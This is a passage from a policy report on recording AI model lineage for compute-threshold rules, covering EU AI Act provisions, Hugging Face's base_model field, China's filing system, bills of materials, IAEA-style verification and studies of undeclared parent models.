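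Under the guidelines, developers who train on non-public synthetic data should count the compute used to generate it, including any samples they threw away. Drafters could borrow this approach for text that another model wrote. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so a teacher with 100 billion weights would add 2 × 10^20 FLOP if it wrote 1 billion tokens and 2 × 10^23 if it wrote 1 trillion. Unlike the teacher's training compute, this figure rises with the amount of text the student learns from, but it is a poor guide to the text's quality.

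A company that modifies another developer's model takes on the duties of a provider, the EU's term for the company responsible for a model, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Those duties cover only the modification, unless the original model has systemic risk. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the cutoff is instead a third of a legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. With a register, the company could look up the original's compute.

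The European Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. It expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but cites no experiments to support one third as the threshold. Few modifications currently come near that threshold. In its FAQ, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

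Merges and long chains could get around this test. In the example, A, B and C each added a sixth of S's compute, so none of their developers would become a provider, even though together they added half. Whoever averaged the three models used almost no compute, and the guidelines do not settle whether the other developers' compute counts as part of that person's modification. In a chain, if ten developers in a row each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they received, the last model will have taken nearly 14 times as much compute as the original, but each developer can argue that it stayed below a third. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could still intervene, but it would need to know about the chain.

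### Allowing for the compute that reuse saves

American rules have treated ancestry less consistently. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identified this gap and another in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They read the bill as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10^26 operations, which would have let a developer stop just short of the threshold and then continue training. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, is clearer because its 10^26 threshold includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that a developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

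Pistillo and Villalobos did not want to count all fine-tuning, most of which takes less than 1 percent of a model's pre-training compute. They noted that Hugging Face already hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's open model, at the end of 2024, far too many for regulators to follow. They looked for a line between ordinary fine-tuning and retraining in disguise, and placed it at the smallest improvement a test could reliably detect. Their data came from the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of how language models improve with scale. Measurements of a model's error there vary by about 1 percent, so an improvement has to be around 2 percent to stand out. Since error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, the compute has to grow by a factor of

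0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent. They rounded this up to 15 percent and proposed counting fine-tuning compute only above that level, whether a developer spends it at once or in instalments.

The calculation rests on a relationship measured in pre-training, and a detectable improvement is not necessarily a dangerous one. Smaller amounts of training can also matter. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that sharply improved a model's performance on some tasks using between 0.1 and 1 percent of its pre-training compute. Their rule improves on the EU's by counting instalments together, which would at least catch a developer who modified the same model repeatedly. It is also stricter. A, B and C each added 16.7 percent, which is above its 15 percent threshold but only half of what would make their developers providers in the EU.

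Pistillo and Villalobos also argued that compute spent on an earlier model can save a larger amount later. One example is model expansion, their term for enlarging a small model and training it further. In an experiment they cite, expanded models needed about half the compute to match ordinary ones, although training the small model had accounted for only 1 percent of the total. Counting the small model's compute barely changes the sum, so cumulative compute would make the expanded model look half as powerful as it is. Estimates of the saving range from 20 to 76 percent. They therefore suggested lowering a 10^26 threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious.

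They proposed a tenfold reduction for distillation and two related techniques, with less support. That figure is at the upper end of their evidence. In one comparison, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary ones, which is only a 2.5-fold reduction. Some of the larger figures describe how much smaller a student was than its teacher, without showing that it was as good. Others come from reinforcement learning agents, not language models. As an alternative, they proposed regulating any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, which would make a precise conversion unnecessary.

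Regulators could apply any of these adjustments only if they knew how a model was made, which is the main practical reason to include a field for the type of relation. Pistillo and Villalobos did not examine merging, but the *Trajectory Soup* results suggest that it might warrant its own adjustment, at least in mid-training.

### Notice of planned merges

Developers use most of the form to report what they have already done, but the last field covers their intentions and is the hardest to fit to the way laboratories work.

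Developers routinely merge models. Some average recent checkpoints during pre-training, which would need no declaration, and others merge separate runs, as Olmo 3's developers did. Cohere, a Canadian company, merged models twice to build Command A (2025). It first trained separate versions of one model to be experts in subjects such as code and mathematics and merged them, then trained a new set of experts from the merged model and merged those.

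Copying the 14-day rule for chips would seriously burden this kind of work. Olmo 3's developers needed only about nine days of computing to turn their base model into Think. Under a 14-day rule, Cohere would have had to wait four weeks for two operations that take very little computing. Laboratories also test many merges and discard most of them, so a rule that applied to each attempt would produce many useless notices.

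Developers often cannot name the ingredients in advance either. Huang and colleagues, for instance, chose theirs only after training the branches. At the start, they could have declared that they would probably merge some branches, but not which checkpoints they would use.

A more workable rule would have developers declare a group of runs when the runs start, naming the seed and each run's expected compute. They could then merge freely within the group and report only the merged model they kept. Officials would still learn the largest possible total early enough to act. If developers declared five branches of 10^23 FLOP from seed S, that total would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and officials could object to the fifth branch before it began. The EU already expects something similar of developers working alone. They should estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run, and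 notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold.

Group declarations would cover only merges within a company or an organised project. People also merge models they have downloaded from strangers, who cannot declare a plan they know nothing about. For these merges, whoever merges the models would have to declare the parents afterwards, or before publishing the result. A developer could also deny having any plan and merge later, so the penalty for an undeclared merge would have to be heavy enough to deter this.

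### Keeping the register small

Proposals to register AI models predate the idea of recording their lineage. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and that registration was the simplest remedy. Companies, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to register. Under their proposal, developers of the largest models would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model and data files. Governments would make it illegal to use an unregistered model, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

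Hadfield and colleagues expected nearly everyone who complied to be harmless. They thought the register would be useful partly because it would draw attention to those who stayed off it. That works only if officials can notice what is missing, and it is easier to notice that a large commercial service is unregistered than that a parent model is missing from a list.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Hadfield, turned the idea into a detailed proposal. Its first design principle is that a register should be "minimal" and require only the information needed for its purposes. The register should mostly collect facts that developers already have, and should not become a licensing system. Developers would check their entries twice a year, and those who failed to comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover. The proposed contents include the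 compute used in training, retraining and post-training, but the summary list has no entry for parent models.

Most of the lineage form passes this test. A developer knows which checkpoint it loaded and how it used the parent, and computing a commitment takes little effort. Estimating compute takes more work, but large developers do it anyway. The field for planned merges fits the test least well, which is a reason to require it only when the combined total could approach the limit.

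Two measures that McKernon and colleagues suggest to reduce developers' work would cause problems for a lineage register. The first would group models into families and let developers keep full information on only the most capable members. But a later developer might have built on a weaker member, such as a base model that its maker has since improved. The second would require developers to register a model before deploying it publicly. In the example, S might never be deployed publicly, because its owner could give it to three partners and release only M. The register would then have no entry for S, which accounts for two thirds of M's compute.

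## Where base models are already recorded

Developers already name their base models in at least four places: on Hugging Face, in documents for the EU's AI Act, in China's filing system for AI services, and in software bills of materials, which list a program's components. Nobody designed any of these to add up training compute, but a register could still borrow from all of them.

### Hugging Face's base_model field

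Each model on Hugging Face has its own page, where the owner uploads the weights and a description called a model card. The card is a text file that begins with a block of labelled, software-readable entries, followed by ordinary prose. The parent model's name goes in the base_model entry.

The owner can fill in the entry through a form on the website, by editing the file, or with a short program. According to *Model Cards*, Hugging Face's guide to these files, many software libraries also add entries automatically when someone uploads a model. A training program could record the parent's name this way without any effort from the owner.

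For the imaginary model M from the previous section, which is an average of A, B and C, the owner would write:

```yaml
base_model:
- example-lab/model-A
- example-lab/model-B
- example-lab/model-C
base_model_relation: merge
```

Each parent's identifier is an account name, a slash and the model's name. A fine-tuned model with one parent would need only one identifier.

The last line is optional, because the site can infer the relation automatically. It assigns one of four labels: "adapter", "merge", "quantized" or "finetune". Hugging Face's guide does not give the rules for this choice, but some clues are fairly obvious. A list of several parents suggests a merge, and adapters and quantized models usually come in recognisable file types. An owner who wants a different label can set it with base_model_relation.

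The site then turns the entries into links. M's page shows A, B and C as its parents, and their pages show S as theirs. Readers can also look up the fine-tuned models, adapters, merges and quantized copies that name S as their base. Hugging Face calls the result a model tree, although a merge has several parents and in a true tree each model would have only one. Each owner declares only their own model's immediate parents, as developers would in the proposed register.

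Merges make this arrangement a little more robust than a simple chain, where one blank entry hides everything before it. If B's owner leaves the field blank, a reader can still trace M back to S through A or C.

At least some users wanted the base model field so they could trace merges. In *Add base model metadata to model card*, the user thesunday proposed the missing entry to the owner of a merged model because it would be "nice to trace the genealogy of merged models". The owner accepted the change and hoped the family tree would grow. Hugging Face came to use the same field for fine-tuned models, merges and quantized copies, so readers can tell them apart only by the relation label.

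### What the field leaves out

The base_model entry names a model's page, not a specific file. If the owner replaces the weights on that page, models made from the old weights will appear to descend from the new ones. Hugging Face keeps a history of each page, so the exact version can usually be cited, but base_model does not require it. A separate field, new_version, links a model to its recommended replacement, which need not have started from the older model's weights. In the guide's example, version 3 of a model called Layla links to version 4.

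A blank field is ambiguous too. It could mean that the developer trained the model from random weights, that the parent is not on Hugging Face, or that the owner did not bother to fill it in. These cases are very different for a compute limit.

The four relation labels do not cover distillation or borrowed components. If Naver had listed Qwen2.5-VL as a base model because it borrowed the vision encoder, the site would probably have labelled Naver's whole 32B model a fine-tuned Qwen. A single label also covers the whole entry, so neither "merge" nor "finetune" fully describes a model made by merging two others and training the result further. The developer could upload the untrained merge as a separate model and name that as the parent, but few people would want to publish an intermediate product just to record the lineage accurately.

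The field has no place for compute or for the multipliers in a merge. Repeated names can also lead to overcounting. The maker of Meta-Llama-3-120B-Instruct stacked layers from a 70-billion-weight model on top of one another, and listed that model seven times. Software that added up the compute for each entry would count the parent's compute seven times unless it first removed duplicates, as in the formula given earlier.

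Hugging Face does not describe any check that the parent an owner names is the real one. Other users can propose a correction, as thesunday did, but the owner decides whether to accept it. This works when the omission is an oversight, but an owner who left out a parent on purpose can decline the correction.

### The EU's two documents

The AI Act has produced two documents in which developers name parent models, one mostly confidential and one public.

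The *Model Documentation Form* (2025), which is confidential, is part of the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's requirements. If a model is "the result of a modification or fine-tuning" of others already on the market, the developer lists those models under "Model dependencies", giving the version if there is more than one. If not, the developer writes "N/A". Requiring "N/A" removes much of the ambiguity of Hugging Face's blank field, because a developer who hides a parent model has to write something false.

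Another entry, "Model authenticity", is for "Evidence that establishes the provenance and authenticity of the model". The form's examples are a hash of the file or, for a model offered only as an online service, the service's web address. Developers need to provide this evidence only where it is available. The hash is of the new model, and the form identifies its parent models only by name and version.

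The two entries go to different people:

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model authenticity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |
| Number of weights | To two significant figures | Within a range | Within a range |

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, sees entries in the forms only on request. It must name the particular entries, state its legal basis and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Companies that build the model into their own products, which the EU calls downstream providers, should get the information meant for them without asking. The European Union's *General Purpose AI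 Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also lets them request further details and normally get an answer within 14 days. Developers keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model goes on the market. An introductory note to the *Transparency Chapter* says that whoever receives the information must keep it confidential.

The EU has a standard form but no central file of completed ones. An official tracing a model's lineage would have to request each developer's form in turn and justify each request.

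A company that modifies another company's model needs to know the original's training compute to apply the one-third test, but the copy of the form that downstream providers receive omits it. The company can't estimate the figure well either, because its copy gives the number of weights only as a range, such as 15 to 50 billion, and leaves out the amount of training data.

Some parent models never appear on the form. An unreleased seed checkpoint is left out because the entry covers only models "previously placed on the market". Models released under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt from the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.

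The public document is a summary of the training content, which every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has to publish, even if the model is open-source. Companies have to use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which includes an entry for model dependencies. This entry covers only parent models on the EU market, but developers also link to each parent's summary where there is one. If everybody complied, readers could follow these links back from model to model, much as they can on Hugging Face.

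The template also covers distillation, which Hugging Face's labels do not. Developers name any model on the market whose outputs they used as training data, and describe any other model they used this way, including their own. They do not have to list models that only cleaned or enriched the data, so the Qwen model that scored Korean documents for Naver would presumably fall outside the rule. The rule is close to the narrow definition suggested earlier. The European Commission gives competition as one reason for the entry, because it may help companies understand how others have used their models.

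The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began on 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025, according to the European Commission.

Before enforcement began, few companies had published a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries in January 2026, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. That was seven months before companies could first be fined, so it is weak evidence of what they do now.

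Two of the summaries show how the chain of links can break. SpeakLeash, an open project that builds Polish language models, described its Bielik v3 as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, but Mistral had apparently published no summary, so a reader could not trace the lineage further. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 was a modified version of an earlier model, but its summary gave no details about that model. Blankvoort and colleagues assumed this was because the earlier model predated the rule, and they were unsure what the law required in such a case. Gaps like this may therefore be legal until at least August 2027.

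Finding the summaries was also hard, because companies can put them in many places. Blankvoort and colleagues used search engines and chatbots, then looked through model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. A lineage register would avoid this problem by keeping all entries in one database. Blankvoort and colleagues also found that free-text answers were hard to compare, which is a reason to use fixed lists for fields such as the type of relation.

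### China's filing system

China's records of base models are a by-product of rules meant mainly to control what AI services tell the public. A company offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must either file the service or register it. If the company has its own model, it files the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. If its application only calls a model that somebody has already filed, for instance through an online interface, it registers with the regulator's local office.

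Filing is the more demanding procedure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise that draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, describes how companies gave officials test accounts before launch. If the officials disliked the results, the company adjusted the model and tried again, sometimes for several rounds. Scholars disagreed over whether to call this registration or licensing. The lawyers said procedures were informal and kept changing, so some of this may be out of date.

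The tests seem to have been mostly about content. Companies submitted documents including a safety self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials could therefore know a good deal about a model's answers without knowing which weights it started from.

One rule dealt with base models directly. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, required a company that built its service on a third party's foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks) to use one filed with the regulator. Read literally, this would have barred a company from launching a service on a foreign open model that nobody had filed.

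Officials developed this document into a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard omits the clause. It keeps a weaker provision that services with a user interface "should" disclose which foundation model they use, but its assessment guide makes this item optional, so a service can pass the assessment without disclosing its model.

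However, the local procedure is still only for applications that call a filed model. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice about recent filings, also requires applications already online to show which filed or registered service they use. They must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Users can then see which approved model an application uses without asking the company.

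The system has grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the second from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and the third from the Cyberspace Administration's notice. In ten months, registered applications more than doubled, while filed services grew by about two thirds. This is some evidence that a government can record which models others depend on in a large and growing market, at least when a company needs the entry to operate lawfully.

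However, it does not record a full lineage. An application that calls a model through an interface contains no new weights, so its entry links a product to a model, not one model to another. If the company behind the filed model had fine-tuned someone else's, the number on the application would not show that. The system probably does not track versions closely either. The Cyberspace Administration reported a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026, and the companies behind more than a thousand services must have updated their models far more often than that.

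### Bills of materials

Software companies keep bills of materials so that, when a component turns out to have a flaw, they can quickly find which products contain it. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe AI models. The OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, added models to CycloneDX in version 1.5 (2023). The Linux Foundation added AI fields to SPDX in version 3.0 (2024).

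In CycloneDX, a model's parents go under the heading "pedigree". A shortened entry for model A might name its parent S like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "model-A",
  "version": "1",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "model-S",
      "version": "base",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 characters)"}]
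    }]
  }
}
```

The entry for S can contain everything that the entry for A can, including a version, a hash and its own pedigree, so one file can cover any number of generations. Of the existing systems, only this one has a standard place for a parent's hash, which the proposed register would use as its commitment.

Nesting the entries repeats shared ancestors when models are merged. In a file for M, the seed S would appear three times, under A, B and C, and software would have to compare the hashes to identify the three entries as the same file and count it once. SPDX avoids the repetition by listing each model once and then stating the relationships between them, such as that S is an ancestor of A. A register's staff would need a graph with this same structure to add up compute.

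SPDX also lets an author mark a group of relationships as complete or incomplete, or decline to say which. A register could usefully copy this. Someone who built on a stranger's model could mark the direct parents as complete and the earlier history as incomplete, so officials would know where to look further.

Both formats are less precise than Hugging Face about how one model came from another. If an entry lists S as an ancestor of A, readers cannot tell whether somebody fine-tuned, pruned or merged S to make A unless the author adds a note. Neither format has a standard field for training compute in FLOP, although both have one for training energy and let authors add their own fields.

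A format also does not make anybody use it. A customer could demand a bill of materials in a contract, or drafters could require one in an agreement, but until then the author decides what goes in and who sees it. Authors can sign the file digitally, which proves who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since. A signature would not expose a missing parent. (Signed records made during training, a stronger kind of evidence, come up later in connection with secret weights.)

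### How the systems compare

The EU's form and its public summary have separate rows here because they differ in almost every respect.

| System | Coverage | Legal force | Depth of ancestry | Publicity | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's base_model | Any model that someone uploads | None | One step per entry, linked into a tree | Public | No routine check; users can propose corrections |
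| EU Model Documentation Form | Models on the EU market, with most open-source models exempt | A voluntary way to meet a legal duty | One step, to parents already on the market | Confidential | The AI Office can request entries |
| EU public summary | All general-purpose models on the EU market | Compulsory, with fines | One step, with a link to the parent's summary | Public | The AI Office can check the answers |
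| China's filing system | AI services for the public | Compulsory | From an application to the filed model it uses | Names and numbers are public | Officials test the model's answers before launch |
| CycloneDX and SPDX | Any model, if someone writes a file for it | None by themselves | Any number of steps | The author decides | The recipient decides |

Only the EU's form records training compute in the same document as the parent models' names, and none of the systems has a place for planned merges. None routinely compares a model's weights with those of its declared parent. The Chinese and EU authorities have the power to examine companies, but they have used or designed it for other purposes.

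The systems with legal force also cover different people from the system with the widest reach, Hugging Face's base_model field. Most people who fine-tune a model stay below the EU's threshold for becoming a provider, so the EU requires neither document from them, but they can fill in base_model in a few seconds. A large company with an unreleased model may have extensive legal duties, but its seed checkpoint has no page on Hugging Face and may never go on the market. That checkpoint matters much more to an agreement on compute than a hobbyist's adapter does.

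Drafters who wanted to connect these records would also have to match the different identifiers for each model. The same model could have an account name and title on Hugging Face, a product name in an EU summary, a filing number in China and a hash in a bill of materials. A register could list all of these next to the model's commitment. This would take little work for open models, since anyone can download the file and compute the hash. It would be harder for a model that a company offers only through a web address, because the company can change the weights behind the address without outsiders noticing.

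## How much goes undeclared

Suppose a developer makes model M by averaging models A, B and C, but declares only A and B as its parents. Everything in the declaration is true, but officials who rely on it will leave C's compute out of M's total. Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if the things it lists are as described, and complete if it lists everything it should. Declarations in a lineage register would need to be both, and completeness is much harder to establish.

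### What nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors originally worked one site at a time (IAEA, 2003). A country reported what material it had and where, and inspectors visited those places to check the stocks and the amounts moving in and out. These visits reliably tested whether what the country reported was correct, but the agency tacitly assumed that the country's first report had left nothing out.

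The discovery of a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s showed that assumption was weak. The agency already had the right to look for undeclared material, but little ability to find it. Its governing bodies reaffirmed the right between 1991 and 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. A reform effort, Programme 93+2, then led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model for supplementary agreements with individual countries. A country with such an agreement reports on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, as well as on research and on making and exporting sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples outside declared sites.

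The agency also had to start evaluating each country as a whole. An inspector can check a declared stock by visiting the building and measuring it, but undeclared material could be anywhere, so no single visit can rule it out. Agency staff now compare each country's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade journals and information from third parties, and ask the country to explain any discrepancies.

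This works only if the country cooperates, sometimes beyond its legal obligations. When the agency checked whether South Africa's first report was complete, the authorities helped throughout a long and difficult process, and the check eventually succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first, but less and less as problems surfaced. In 2003 the agency still could not say whether North Korea's first report was complete.

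Even with legal duties and inspectors, it is hard to confirm that declarations are complete. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could say this only of declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. This does not mean it was accusing those countries of hiding any. A later EU statement to the agency's board, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the numbers as 75 and 63.

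A register could adapt several of the agency's checks:

| What the IAEA examines | A possible equivalent for a lineage register |
|---|---|
| Whether the declared programme is internally consistent | Whether a model's size, data and compute fit together and fit its declared parent |
| Production, imports and stocks of material, against declared use | A developer's chip time, against the compute it declared |
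| Imports of specified equipment, against the declared programme | Models that companies license to others, against the licensees' declarations |
| Plausible ways of acquiring weapons material | Ways of acquiring a strong checkpoint, such as downloading, buying or stealing one |
| Environmental samples | Comparisons of a new model's weights with those of known models |

The second row would work less well for models than for uranium. Nuclear material that arrives in one place has left another, so the accounts should balance, but copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place. Chip records could expose undeclared training but not an undeclared download, because a developer who secretly starts from somebody else's checkpoint can still report its own chip use accurately. A model that was better than its declared compute could explain would be more likely to expose the developer.

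Since 1974 the agency has offered simplified terms to countries with little or no nuclear material. In 2005 its board decided that the original terms were a weakness in the system and revised them. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about countries still on the original terms, of which there were 15 in 2024. A lineage register would also need exemptions for small models, and officials would need some way to check that an exempt model was small.

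### What people volunteer on Hugging Face

Nobody inspects AI models in this way, so the available figures come from what people choose to write on Hugging Face. The most direct count, now old, is in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), which examined more than 800,000 models. About 290,000 (36 percent) had no model card. The researchers used a language model to check the roughly 510,000 existing cards, and about 35 percent contained nothing useful about the model's origins. Altogether, about 60 percent of the models had no card or an uninformative one.

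The remaining 330,000 cards often named only the foundation model at the start of the line, not the model that the owner had trained further. Horwitz and colleagues read 500 randomly chosen cards and estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 named the actual parent. That is at most about 165,000 cards, or a fifth of all the models.

Some of the other four fifths of owners had trained their models from scratch and had no parent to name. The census did not count these separately, so it does not show how many owners left something out. Naming only the first model in the line is also much better than naming none if the purpose is to add up compute. In the earlier example, if someone fine-tuned A but named only S, officials would miss the 10^23 FLOP that went into A but still count the 6 × 10^23 FLOP that went into S.

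A later snapshot, from January 2025, shows that a field can be filled in for nearly every model and still not be very useful. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) studied 317,133 language models that had a configuration file, which tells software how to assemble the model and often records where the starting model came from. The researchers checked this file first, then the base_model entry if the file had nothing or too little, and found some kind of parent name for 93 percent of the models.

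The researchers could not trace many of these names to a model. One listed parent was /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x, a temporary folder on somebody's computer. Once the researchers kept only parents that they could match to a model in their own collection, 150,951 parent-child pairs remained. A merge counts once for each of its parents, so at most 48 percent of the models had a parent that the researchers could trace.

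The collection itself may be incomplete. It began with 1,048,575 entries, exactly the number of rows that fit in an Excel sheet below a header. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) cites a crawl from a month earlier that already contained 1.2 million models. If a spreadsheet cut off the rest, the published figures don't show which models are missing.

Entries that name a temporary folder would be easy to improve, though. The software loaded the parent file but recorded only its location. If it had also recorded a fingerprint of the file's contents, anyone with a copy of the same file could have identified the parent. The register's software could also flag any entry whose parent was not in the register, or that named the model as its own parent.

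Ajibode and colleagues also noticed no disagreements where the configuration file and the model card both named a parent. This is only weak evidence that the declarations are correct, because both come from the same owner.

Owners said less about how they had made their models. Ajibode and colleagues searched configuration files, tags and model names for clues such as "4bit" or "merged", and could identify the method for 47 percent of the models. They then trained classifiers to guess the rest. Including these guesses increased the number of chains in which they could follow the methods from step to step from 31,795 to 131,788. If the guesses are roughly right, the information owners volunteered had revealed only about a quarter of these chains.

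The largest recent study provides less information about parent models than its size suggests. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2.94 million records and analysed the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool that writes a CycloneDX bill of materials from each model's public page and scores it out of 100, and the average score was 54.

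Drafters cannot use that score to work out how many parents are missing, because the fields that the researchers report do not include one for a parent model. A fifth of the marks are for items that every file had, such as the format name and a serial number. Several other fields, including the model's intended use, were empty in all 97,940 files. It is hard to believe that no owner had described the intended use, so the tool probably failed to find it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may have affected which fields appear.

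Still, they found that although practically every file had a description, only 211 of the descriptions, or 0.2 percent, were more than placeholder text. Officials who checked only whether the field was filled in would have concluded that the descriptions were complete.

Podstawski's audit tested how often the text of a model card names the right parent. It used 2,055 test cases, 94 percent of them fine-tuned models, from a benchmark built on Hugging Face data from December 2024. The benchmark omits each card's header, where the base_model entry would be. A simple program picked out every model identifier in the remaining text. The right parent was among them in 54.3 percent of cases, nearly always as the first one mentioned.

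The 54 percent figure measures how often a card's text identifies the model's base in a form that a program can pick out. It does not estimate how many owners declare a parent, because all of these models already had a recorded base. A card that said only "a fine-tuned Llama" would probably have counted as a failure.

The audit also showed that two incomplete sources can identify a model's base better together than either does alone. Podstawski compared the text with a method that ignores it and predicts the base from the pattern of links between other models. On a scale where 1 means that the right base always comes first, each scored about 0.55. Ranking the models named in the text first, and the rest by the other method, raised the score to 0.83. The IAEA does this kind of cross-checking on a much larger scale. A prediction would give officials a reason to ask a developer about a missing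 parent, but it would not prove that there was one.

None of the four studies reports how many owners fill in base_model when their model has a parent, which is the figure drafters would most want. Erfan and colleagues also collected base-model information, so someone could probably work out at least part of the answer from their data.

### Composer 2

Commercial developers leave out parent models too. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it started from. A model identifier, the name that software uses to request a particular model, revealed that the parent was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

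Cursor then said that about a quarter of the compute used to make the finished model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Moonshot replied that the use was authorised. Cursor later disclosed the base model.

A quarter is enough to matter to a compute limit. Suppose a company used 8 × 10^23 FLOP on its own training and the base accounted for a quarter of the total. The full figure would be about 1.07 × 10^24, so leaving out the parent would bring the model back under a limit of 10^24. The case also fits awkwardly with the idea that a modification is a small addition to somebody else's work. By Cursor's account, its own training took about three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the EU's cutoff for treating a modifier as a provider. (This assumes that Cursor and the EU would count the same things.)

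Moonshot had authorised the use, so Cursor had no licence breach to hide, and it must have known which model it had started from. The remaining explanations are oversight or a commercial reason, such as wanting customers to see the model as Cursor's own, and the public facts do not establish which is correct.

The truth came out through an identifier, which is less reassuring, because a company that wanted to hide a parent could rename the model before launch. Moonshot's reply suggests a more reliable check, since the owner of a parent model may know who is using it. If companies that license models to others had to report their licensees, officials could compare those reports with developers' declarations, much as the IAEA compares exports with imports. That would not help with models that anyone can download anonymously.

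### Which omissions a legal duty would cure

Indifference is probably the most common reason that owners on Hugging Face leave out a model's parent. They gain little by filling in the field and face no penalty for leaving it blank. A legal duty to declare parents should work well for these owners, especially if a model cannot be sold or put online without a register entry. China's register of applications grew quickly under a rule of this kind. But indifferent owners can also enter meaningless text, as the placeholder descriptions show, so the register's software would have to check that each parent exists and that its fingerprint matches.

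A duty to declare helps much less when owners don't know what their model was built from. Someone who downloads a merged model from a stranger may have no way to find out what went into it, and the threat of a fine would only encourage guessing. It would be better to let owners mark a model's history as incomplete, as SPDX does. Some owners may also seem not to know only because the question is unclear. An owner asked what a model is "based on" could reasonably answer "Llama", even if the direct parent was somebody's fine-tuned copy of Llama. The proposed form avoids this by asking for direct parents.

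Companies with commercial reasons for silence are a harder case. They may not want customers to know that they relied on a competitor, or competitors to know how they built their models. A confidential register would remove much of this motive, since a company could tell officials about a parent without announcing it. But it would also shut out the people who have caught the omissions so far. Outsiders compared Naver's vision encoder with Alibaba's, and Composer 2's parent came to light through an identifier, not an inspection. One compromise would be to publish the names of parents and keep compute figures and merge formulas secret. Companies like Cursor would then have to disclose what they may most want to keep quiet, but outside scrutiny would probably do more for an agreement about compute than sparing them embarrassment would.

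A developer that leaves out a parent to get around a compute limit is already breaking the agreement, and a duty to declare won't by itself deter it. But if officials reject blank entries, the developer has to name a false parent, which a comparison of weights could expose, or claim that it trained the model from random weights. Few developers train large models from scratch, and those that do should have chip records of a long pre-training run, so a false claim would stand out if officials checked those records. A developer could still declare one real parent and leave out another, as in the example of M, which would be harder to notice.

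### From hobbyists to large developers

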